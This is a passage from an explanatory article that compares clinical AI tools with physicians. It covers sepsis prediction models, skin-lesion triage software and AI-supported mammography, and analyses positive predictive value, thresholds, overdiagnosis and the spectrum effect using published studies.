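The most the model could have added was the 183 patients whom it flagged and clinicians did not treat in time. Finding them would have meant evaluating 6,971 patients, or 38 for each one. Epic cited the same 183 patients in its defence. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement that the model's purpose was to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss. Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid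 response team but not for ward staff, and had not tuned the model to the hospital. The threshold objection is weak, because the threshold of 6 was the hospital's own setting and was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but could also have missed more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them.

A later study at the same hospital raised a more serious problem. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the model in three ways on 77,582 hospitalizations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

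| Scores counted | Sensitivity | PPV | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Only those before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the prevalence, so an alert carried no information. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score, and the case could then count as one the model had detected.

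### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a different algorithm that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3 for deciding which patients count as having sepsis. This research definition requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

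Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
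| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

At the same sensitivity, the old version's PPV was between 7% and 14%. The new version is clearly better, but between 74% and 87% of the patients it flags, depending on the health system, still don't develop sepsis. The rarity of sepsis only partly explains this. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet the PPV was higher at MetroHealth because the false positive rate was 4% there and 17% at Michigan. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model does better where a larger share of patients arrive already infected, since sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict.

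The new version also seems to do more than copy the clinicians. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell slightly, to 0.80–0.90. In the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the health system. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found no loss when they excluded scores after the first culture or antibiotic order, but excluding those after the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

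The definition of sepsis still depends on what clinicians did. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If clinicians missed a septic patient, a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. An alert could also prompt the culture and antibiotics that made it count as correct, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version replaced the old.

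Dutta and colleagues avoided that second problem by running the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. At thresholds that balanced sensitivity and specificity, the PPV was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under the definition used in American hospital quality reporting and 5.9% under a public health surveillance definition. Sepsis was rarer under the last two definitions.

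All of these PPVs count each patient once, but a clinician may see several alerts about the same person. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the new version at three other Massachusetts hospitals without retraining it locally (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The PPV was 14.5% per hospitalization, or six false alerts for each true one. When they checked every hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

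### A thousand patients at two thresholds

Dutta and colleagues reported sensitivity and PPV for Massachusetts patients at a score of 9 and at a higher threshold that finds 60% of cases, so their results show what a hospital gains and loses by moving the threshold. About 29 in every 1,000 of their patients had sepsis.

| Per 1,000 patients | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 211 | 88 |
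| True cases found | 24 | 18 |
| Cases missed | 5 | 11 |
| Work-ups that find no sepsis | 187 | 70 |
| PPV | 11% | 20% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 9 | 5 |

The lower threshold finds six or seven more cases but adds 117 false alarms, or about 18 for each extra case, so the PPV of the additional alerts is only about 5%. A hospital choosing between the two thresholds should look at that figure rather than the 11% average, which includes the easier cases that both thresholds catch.

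These studies did not time bedside reviews, but if each took 10 minutes, the false alarms would take up 31 hours of staff time at the lower threshold and 12 at the higher one. Some of that time would be useful, because a patient without sepsis may be deteriorating for another reason. But repeated alerts about the same patients would add to the total.

### Emergency physicians in the first 15 minutes

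*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack, Scott and colleagues, 2024) measured how well doctors recognise sepsis soon after a patient arrives. At an urban American hospital, 59 attending physicians rated the probability of sepsis in critically ill patients on a scale from 0 to 100, first at 15 minutes after arrival and again at 60 minutes. The study excluded injured patients, transfers and patients with obvious diagnoses such as cardiac arrest. Of the 2,484 patients included, 275 (11%) later received a discharge diagnosis of sepsis.

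The physicians' ratings at 15 minutes had an AUC of 0.90. A machine-learning model built from the data available at that time scored 0.84, and four standard checklists scored 0.66 or 0.67. The checklists were at a disadvantage because the researchers had to calculate them afterwards from incomplete charts. For example, only 2% of patients had enough data at 15 minutes to calculate the full Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, one of the four checklists (Morgenstern, 2024, *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*).

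Morgenstern, an emergency physician who believes the result and admits a bias towards clinical judgment, thinks the study's main weakness is its use of discharge codes to decide who had sepsis. A patient can arrive with one illness, catch an infection in hospital and leave with a discharge code for sepsis. The physicians had given low ratings to ten patients with that code, yet all ten got antibiotics in the emergency department, so the ratings don't show whom the physicians would have treated. The hospital also had laboratory results within 15 minutes, and being asked about sepsis may have made the physicians think of it more often.

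The physicians' 0.90 and the Epic models' scores, 0.82 to 0.92 for the revised model and 0.63 for the original, come from different tasks. Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether the software has caught up with doctors.

| | Physicians | Original Epic model, 2021 | Revised Epic model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Critically ill, newly arrived | Admitted to one hospital | Emergency and admitted patients, four health systems |
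| Share with sepsis | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| When assessed | 15 minutes after arrival | Repeatedly until onset | Repeatedly until onset |
| Answer key | Discharge diagnosis | Surveillance criteria, or billing codes plus clinical signs | Sepsis-3 |
| Credit for cases clinicians had already recognised | Does not apply | Yes | Yes, but also tested without them |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 |

The severity of the patients' illness probably matters most. Two-thirds of the patients in the study by Dutta and colleagues went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily give someone with a sprained ankle a lower sepsis score than someone in intensive care. Among the 1,245 patients in the most urgent triage category, 18% of whom had sepsis, the revised model's AUC was only 0.74. These patients are the most similar to those Knack and colleagues studied, so the physicians may well be better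 than the model at judging the critically ill. This is uncertain because the studies used different hospitals and reference standards.

Timing also differs, which affects the result. The revised model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who became septic before that hour ended. These patients made up 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the health system. The physicians made their first judgments during that same hour.

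The fairest comparison is within the study by Knack and colleagues, where the physicians scored 0.90 and the machine-learning model 0.84, because both assessed patients from the same group at the same moment. Even there, the physicians could see the patient, and their early opinion may have influenced the discharge diagnosis. Such comparisons are rare. SGEM's *More than a feeling* (2024), a podcast review of the study with Morgenstern as guest, cites a survey of one emergency medicine journal from 1998 to 2015, in which only 11% of studies of decision aids compared them with physicians' judgment.

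### Which costs of false alerts have researchers measured?

Researchers have counted alerts much more carefully than they have studied the consequences. Wong, Otles and colleagues wrote that the original model created "a large burden of alert fatigue", in which staff who see too many false warnings begin to ignore them. They counted the alerts but did not measure how staff responded. In CAP Today, a member of one hospital's team estimated that staff responded to 50 to 60% of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes, and partly blamed staff turnover at a teaching hospital for this. That figure can't show how much of the problem is fatigue without a comparison between periods with many and few false alerts.

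The evidence also lacks a count of the extra antibiotic courses that false alerts cause. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms "could result in potentially harmful overuse of treatments", and Dutta and colleagues also mention overtreatment, but neither study measured it. The harm from the drugs themselves is better established. In CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, Prescott, first author of the 2026 guideline, says that some broad-spectrum antibiotics deplete healthy gut bacteria, with consequences linked to worse outcomes.

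Hospitals often try to reduce alert fatigue by silencing further alerts about a patient for several hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, and found that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They think early false alarms were suppressing the later alerts that staff most needed, just as sepsis was about to begin.

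### Do the alerts save lives?

Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might strike a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. The revised model's PPV did not reach 50% at any threshold in Massachusetts. Defenders of the model can reply that 60% is far too strict, because reviewing an alert takes minutes and delaying treatment can kill. Observational studies support the point about delay, and Dutta and colleagues cite a 4% increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed.

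But patients whose treatment is delayed differ from other patients, and a randomised trial cited by SGEM found no benefit from earlier antibiotics. In the trial, 2,698 patients with suspected sepsis received either antibiotics in the ambulance or usual care. The ambulance group got antibiotics 96 minutes earlier, but 8% of each group died within 28 days. Morgenstern concludes that early treatment may matter in septic shock but probably doesn't in milder cases.

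The best-known result in favour of machine-learning alerts comes from a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which summarises a study of 6,877 septic patients at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. If prompt confirmation caused all of that difference, and had the same effect on the 24 cases found at the lower threshold in the worked example, it would prevent about 0.8 deaths per 1,000 patients. At 10 minutes per review, each life saved would take about 45 hours of staff time, which most hospitals would gladly accept. The case for the alerts therefore depends less on the PPV than on whether prompt confirmation really reduces mortality.

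The TREWS study can't show whether faster responses to alerts reduce deaths, because it didn't randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates it at serious risk of bias, since clinicians may respond faster to obvious infections or on better-staffed shifts. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that another system was associated with a 1.9-point fall in sepsis mortality, but in a before-and-after study. For the Epic model, Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting fewer deaths. That was also a before-and-after study, and it identified sepsis from billing codes, so greater awareness of sepsis may simply have added milder cases to the later period.

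Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour when doctors had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a trial in which machine-learning alerts for septic shock had no material effect on early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%), time to antibiotics or the rate of shock.

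The strongest evidence that alerts prevent deaths comes from SCREEN, a trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals with about 60,000 patients. The wards switched on an electronic alert at different times, in random order. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports significantly lower 90-day in-hospital mortality with screening. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that patients with an alert were also more likely to have a lactate test and an order for intravenous fluids, so the alerts probably changed care.

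SCREEN tested an alert based on a simple three-item checklist, qSOFA, rather than machine learning. NEJM Clinician explains that the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician whenever at least two items were positive, and that the hospitals had trained staff how to respond. In the study by Knack and colleagues, qSOFA had an AUC of 0.67, far below the physicians' 0.90. The alert could still save lives on a ward, where a doctor may not see a patient for hours, because it prompted clinicians to use their own judgment sooner.

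## Cancer referral and screening: where a low positive predictive value is accepted

English general practitioners (GPs) decide whom to refer for suspected cancer using guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015) generally recommends an urgent referral, or an urgent test such as endoscopy, when a symptom or combination of symptoms has a PPV of at least 3%, meaning that at least 3% of adults who see a GP with it turn out to have cancer. For a symptom that only just qualifies, 97 of every 100 patients referred will not have cancer. The original Epic sepsis alert drew criticism for a PPV of 12%, which would be high for urgent cancer referrals in England.

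Few of NICE's earlier recommendations had corresponded to a PPV below 5%. The committee that revised them wanted GPs to refer patients sooner, and it made patients' views central to its decision. It also recognised that a lower threshold would cost more, cause more anxiety and expose more people to the side effects of investigations. No good economic study existed, so the committee chose 3%, which it thought would not overwhelm hospitals or greatly increase harm. NICE has since called the threshold consensus-based and pragmatic, and still uses it. In April 2026 NICE added a minimum age of 60 to its advice on unexplained weight loss, because the PPV reached 3% from that age.

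The committee set a threshold below 3% for children, who have more years of life to gain from a cure, and for tests that GPs can arrange themselves, such as a chest X-ray. It considered a different threshold for cancers with a poor prognosis but kept 3%, because for many of them there was no evidence that earlier detection would help.

In practice, about 6% of urgent referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, according to Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025). The average should be above 3%, since 3% is the minimum for each symptom and some symptoms are much more predictive. The 6% is a more useful physician benchmark for a referral tool than the 80% from outpatient clinics. If a tool assessed the same kind of patients as GPs do, it could be wrong about 94% of those it flagged and still match GPs' PPV. To perform as well as GPs, it would also have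 to find as many of the cancers, which PPV doesn't measure.

A tool that looks for one cancer at a time can appear less useful than it is. The PPV of fatigue, for example, may not reach 3% for any single cancer. NICE's committee therefore added up each symptom's PPVs across cancers and looked again at any symptom whose total reached 2%. It used 2% because the totals were probably underestimates.

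### How many unnecessary tests one cancer is worth

Net benefit, the measure applied earlier to the Kenyan dengue diagnoses, makes this trade-off explicit. It depends on *t*, the lowest probability of disease at which one would choose the confirmatory test. At a *t* of 10%, one true positive offsets nine false positives. By the same reasoning, NICE's 3% threshold implies that finding one cancer justifies about 32 unnecessary referrals.

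The right value of *t* depends on how harmful the test is and how effective treatment is. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) think it would be unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before a prostate biopsy. They also think a threshold as low as 2 or 3% would be hard to justify, because the procedure is painful and can cause sepsis. They consider such a low threshold plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer. A more effective treatment also lowers *t*, because finding the disease does more good.

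Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, 60 of whom have cancer. It flags 1,000 people, including 50 of the 60, so its PPV is 5%. The table gives the net benefit, measured in cancers found, for two confirmatory tests. The first is a cheap, safe test that people would accept if their risk of cancer were at least 1%, which means that finding one cancer is worth 99 unnecessary tests. The second is an invasive test that they would accept only if their risk were at least 10%.

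| Who has the confirmatory test | Safe test, *t* = 1% | Invasive test, *t* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The 1,000 people flagged | 50 − 950 / 99 = 40 | 50 − 950 / 9 = −56 |
| All 10,000 people | 60 − 9,940 / 99 = −40 | 60 − 9,940 / 9 = −1,044 |

The tool is clearly worth using before the safe test, and better than testing everybody, but using the same predictions before the invasive test does more harm than good. Acting on a tool's alerts is better than doing nothing only if the PPV is higher than the threshold *t*, so this tool breaks even at a threshold of 5%.

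A developer can often make such a tool useful by adding the safe test before the invasive one. If the safe test had 90% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors were unrelated to the tool's, 45 people with cancer and 95 without it would go on to the invasive test. The PPV would then be 32%, and the net benefit of the invasive tests would be 45 − 95 / 9, or about 34 cancers.

### A PPV of 0.86% for pancreatic cancer

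A PPV that is too low to justify a test can still show that a model has learned something. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) trained the RAVEN model on health records from NYU Langone Health and used it to predict which patients would develop each of seven diseases within five years. When the model flagged the 1% of records with the highest risk of pancreatic cancer, the PPV was 0.86%.

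The positive predictive value is low, but pancreatic cancer was nearly six times as common in the flagged group as in the whole population, where only about 0.15% of records were followed by the disease within five years. In 100,000 records, the model would flag 1,000 and find about nine of the 150 future cancers. Its false positive rate would be about 1%.

PPV divided by prevalence equals sensitivity divided by the share of patients flagged, so diseases are easy to compare. Flagging the top 1% found between 3.1% and 9.3% of future cases, depending on the disease, so the flagged groups had between 3.1 and 9.3 times the average risk. Pancreatic cancer was in the middle of that range, although its PPV was the lowest of the seven diseases. Heart failure had a PPV of 35%, about 40 times that of pancreatic cancer, mainly because it is much more common.

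The ratio doesn't show whether anyone should act on the prediction. Doctors would have to investigate about 116 flagged people for each one who later developed pancreatic cancer. A scan might also come too early, since Gao and colleagues left out cancers diagnosed in the first year after the prediction. When the model flagged the top 5%, the PPV fell to 0.42%, and the extra 4,000 people per 100,000 would include only about 12 future cases. The model might be less useful for choosing healthy people to scan than for prompting a GP to investigate new symptoms sooner.

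### Software that triages skin lesions

Some English hospitals now use AI to assess photographs of suspicious skin lesions after an urgent GP referral. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 1,230 lesions that a system called DERM assessed at a hospital department in North West England. The main comparison with dermatologists covers 353 lesions that had a biopsy. The published percentages imply that 148 of these were cancers.

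| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% (141 of 148) | 89% (131 of 148) |
| False positive rate | 79% (162 of 205) | 39% (80 of 205) |
| PPV | 47% | 62% |
| Exact diagnosis correct (318 lesions) | 29% | 62% |

DERM's PPV of 47% is high by the standards of cancer referral mainly because 42% of the biopsied lesions were cancers. A positive result from DERM raised the probability of cancer only from 42% to 47%, whereas a positive result from the dermatologists raised it to 62%.

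The prevalence was so high because doctors had selected the lesions several times. A GP had thought each one suspicious enough for an urgent referral. The hospital had excluded lesions that DERM can't assess, including ulcerated ones, those wider than 2.3 centimetres and those on the palms, soles or genitals. Then a dermatologist had decided that a biopsy was necessary. The calculation therefore omits harmless lesions that DERM flagged but a dermatologist cleared by eye, which makes DERM's PPV too high for judging it as a referral tool.

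DERM sent 711 lesions straight to a face-to-face appointment, and dermatologists biopsied 318 of them. At least four of the 148 cancers came from a different group, so no more than 144 of the 711 were confirmed cancers. The corrected PPV is therefore roughly 20% at most, though it would be higher if some of the lesions left without a biopsy were cancers. This is still far above NICE's 3% threshold, and the immediate consequence of a false positive is an appointment the patient would have had anyway under the old system.

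The same selection affects the dermatologists' figures. Their sensitivity of 89% is based only on the first diagnosis listed on the biopsy request, but they ordered a biopsy for all 148 cancers, including the 17 for which they listed something else first. They could also see DERM's diagnosis before making their own, so the two sets of answers weren't independent. The GPs' referral letters named the exact diagnosis in 22.5% of cases, slightly less often than DERM. This is a weak benchmark, because a GP who refers a mole to rule out melanoma may not think melanoma is the most likely diagnosis.

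Earnshaw and colleagues also considered whether DERM could discharge patients without human review, which NHS policy now permits. At this hospital, a dermatologist checked the images whenever DERM proposed a discharge. Excluding images the software couldn't use, dermatologists reviewed 311 lesions, discharged 231 and sent 80 to a clinic. Four lesions that DERM had classified as benign were cancers (one squamous cell and three basal cell carcinomas). Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature.

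The results are more mixed when judged against NICE's threshold. Four cancers among 311 lesions is a risk of 1.3%, too low for an urgent referral, although this may be an underestimate because nobody biopsied the 231 lesions that were discharged. Among the 80 sent to a clinic, the rate was 5%, above the threshold. The check therefore seems worthwhile as long as looking at a photograph is cheap, but with only four cancers, the true rate among lesions sent to a clinic could be from about 1% to 12%.

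Other tools also trade specificity for sensitivity. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* summarises the PROVE-AI study, in which an algorithm had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 37.4% for melanoma on 603 lesions, 95 of which were melanomas. That implies a PPV of 22% at a prevalence of 16%. The review notes that dermatologists became better at distinguishing melanomas after seeing the algorithm's score, whereas automatically biopsying every lesion it flagged would have meant unnecessary biopsies for about six in ten of the lesions that were not melanomas. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports that DermaSensor, a device for primary care doctors in the United States, had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of only 20.7–32.5%.

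Preselection is common in this research. The nine studies in *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?* covered 43,422 lesions, and 39% were malignant. If only 6% were malignant, as among English urgent referrals for all cancers, a tool with PROVE-AI's sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of 9%. (The real figure might be better, because a less selected group would contain more lesions that are obviously harmless.)

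Some developers still take their clinician benchmark from other studies. *Advancing skin cancer detection through deep learning and fusion of patient metadata* compares a model's 98.75% sensitivity with 96% for clinicians examining patients in person, a figure from Cochrane reviews. Both figures are for a specificity of about 80%, which makes the comparison fairer, but the patients were different, and a difference in case mix could easily explain a gap of under three percentage points. The choice of study can change the benchmark by far more. In *Teledermatology vs. Face-to-Face Dermatology for the Diagnosis of Melanoma*, a review of clinicians who mostly worked from images, sensitivity for melanoma ranged from 6.8% to 100%.

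### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest comparison in cancer detection is MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the software Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, but radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

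*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the recalls and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

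| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

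Most recalled women in both groups did not have cancer, but the PPV was about 40 times the prevalence. The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so the extra recalls added almost no false positives. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

The radiologists' 73.8% is a fair benchmark for the 80.5% because women were assigned to the two groups at random. With more than 50,000 women in each, the groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers and the same mix of easy and difficult cases. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the computer assigned each woman after her mammogram, so the allocation could not affect the quality of the image. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for. In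 both groups, biopsies and surgical samples determined which recalled women had cancer. None of the cross-study comparisons in earlier sections had these safeguards.

A randomised comparison does not require the tool and the clinicians to assess the same patients. That would have been difficult here, because once a radiologist recalls a woman on the AI's advice, nobody can observe what would have happened to her without it.

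The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, which could have influenced their decisions. The trial also tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not show that the software is better than radiologists. The software labelled 655 mammograms "extra high risk", and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 39% of them. If they had recalled everyone with a score of 10, the recall rate would have been at least 7.2% instead of 2.1%, and the PPV could not have exceeded about 9%.

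A developer in another country can't use the 73.8% or the PPV as a benchmark either. Hernström and colleagues note that Swedish recall rates are low by international standards. They cite a Spanish study in which AI raised the recall rate from 6.2% to 6.6% and the cancers found from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, which implies that the PPV of recall rose from about 9% to 12%. Spanish radiologists recalled women at about three times the Swedish rate, so a PPV of 12% with AI in Spain does not mean that the software was worse than Swedish radiologists working without it.

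False positives also accumulate over repeated screening. Most Swedish women are invited every 18 to 24 months between the ages of 40 and 74, or about 20 times. If every woman had a 1.5% chance of a false alarm in each round, about a quarter would have at least one. The true share is probably lower, because some women are more likely to have repeated false alarms.

### Cancers that might never have caused harm

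Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a false positive because the biopsy confirms the disease. The patient may then have surgery or other treatment that brings no benefit, but is still counted as a true positive when PPV is calculated.

NICE tells GPs only to "consider" referral after a raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test, partly because the test's PPV is probably low and partly because many prostate cancers grow too slowly to shorten a man's life. A lower PSA threshold would find more cancers but also lead to more unnecessary biopsies and overtreatment. Vickers and colleagues address the risk of overtreatment in their prostate example by counting only high-grade cancers as true positives.

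The Swedish trial can't measure overdiagnosis directly, but its interval cancer rates provide some evidence. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers. If all of them would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11 that could be due to chance. Some of the remaining 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. A chance difference between the groups may also explain part of the gap.

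This affects the main result, because the trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, compared with 73.8% in the control group. About two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from a fall in interval cancers.

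The types of cancer are partly reassuring. AI-supported screening found 53 more invasive cancers and 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Both groups had three low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the type most associated with overdiagnosis. The AI-supported group had 12 more high-grade ones, which are likely to become invasive, and nine more of intermediate grade, which Hernström and colleagues accept could add to overdiagnosis. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

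Recalculating the PPV with stricter definitions of a true positive shows how much depends on these early cancers.

| What counts as a true positive | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Any breast cancer | 30.5% (338 of 1,110) | 25.5% (262 of 1,027) |
| Invasive cancers | 24.3% (270 of 1,110) | 21.1% (217 of 1,027) |
| Invasive cancers, excluding the lowest grade | 15.3% (170 of 1,110) | 14.6% (150 of 1,027) |

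The last row is too strict, since it treats high-grade in situ cancers and all the lowest-grade invasive cancers as harmless. Even with those excluded, the AI group had 20 more cancers for 83 more recalls, or about one extra cancer for every four extra recalls. The case for AI support therefore holds even on a pessimistic view of overdiagnosis, though its advantage in PPV nearly disappears. The next screening rounds could show how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier, because any that were should leave more cancers to be found in the women screened without AI than in those screened with it.

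## What must match before a physician figure can serve as a benchmark

The Swedish screening trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. In the other studies, the clinicians and the tool usually differed in something besides skill, or nobody measured the clinicians' performance. The table gives the clinicians' result first and the tool's second.

| Case | Patients | Prevalence | Information available | Answer key | Result, clinicians / tool | Same patients? |
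|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic, 1975 | 80 referred patients | Unknown for any one disease | Referral letter and history | Clinic's diagnosis two months later | Agreement 82.5% / no tool | No tool |
| Symptom checkers | 45 written cases | One-third emergencies, by design | The written case | Case's listed diagnosis | Top-1 accuracy 72% / 34% | Yes |
| MAI-DxO | 304 published hard cases | Everyone ill | Any finding or test requested | Published diagnosis | Accuracy 36% / 83% | Same collection of cases |
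| Knee questionnaire | 234 orthopaedic patients | 65% osteoarthritis | Surgeon: consultation. Tool: questionnaire | Surgeon's recorded diagnosis | Not scored / accuracy 84% | Surgeons supplied the answers |
| Dengue in Kenya | 1,861 feverish children | 7.8% | Symptoms and examination; clinicians also had malaria tests | Laboratory tests | PPV 8% / 22% (best algorithm) | Yes |
| Sepsis on arrival | 2,484 critically ill patients | 11% | Physician: bedside. Tool: data recorded so far | Discharge diagnosis | AUC 0.90 / 0.84 | Yes |
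| Revised Epic sepsis alerts | 227,091 hospital encounters | 1.8–6.4% | Tool: hospital record | Sepsis-3 | Not scored / PPV 13–26% | No clinician figure |
| Breast screening | 105,934 women | About 0.7% | Mammogram, plus a risk score in the AI group | Biopsy and two years of follow-up | Sensitivity 73.8% / 80.5% | No, but assigned at random |

We cannot rank the clinicians by their results (82.5%, 72%, 36%, 8%, 0.90 and 73.8%) because these come from six different measures, at prevalences from under 1% to 100%.

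In all the cases except those from Kenya and Sweden, the answer key depended at least partly on what doctors had concluded, ordered or written down.

Testing the tool and the clinicians on the same patients gives both the same case mix and prevalence, and usually the same reference diagnoses. They may still have different information about those patients. In Kenya, for example, only the clinicians had malaria test results.

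### Sensitivity and specificity change with the patients too

When a clinician figure comes from a different population, the usual remedy is to keep the sensitivity and specificity and recalculate the PPV at the new prevalence, as earlier sections did several times. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes them as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, but notes that study design and population can indirectly change them.

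Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the objection to a 1978 article in which Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. A pregnancy test, for example, would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because nearly everyone at the clinic is either clearly pregnant or a friend or relative who probably isn't, while the community includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

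Usher-Smith and colleagues use a simulation to show how the effect arises. Suppose diabetes means a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L, and a test measures glucose with some error. Most of the people it misclassifies have a true level close to 7. In a population where diabetes is rare, many of those who have it are only just above 7, so the same test at the same threshold misses a larger share of them and its sensitivity falls. Its specificity rises because most healthy people are far below 7.

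The same pattern appears in real studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses which found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in about a third of them. In one, on CT scans for blood clots in the lung, estimated specificity was 97% where a quarter of the patients had a clot and 58% where 82% did. In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed 6,909 studies of medical tests. In studies where more than 75% of patients had the disease, the odds of detecting a sick patient were about twice as high as in studies where at most 25% did (odds ratio 1.98), while the odds of correctly clearing a healthy patient were little more than a quarter as high (0.28).

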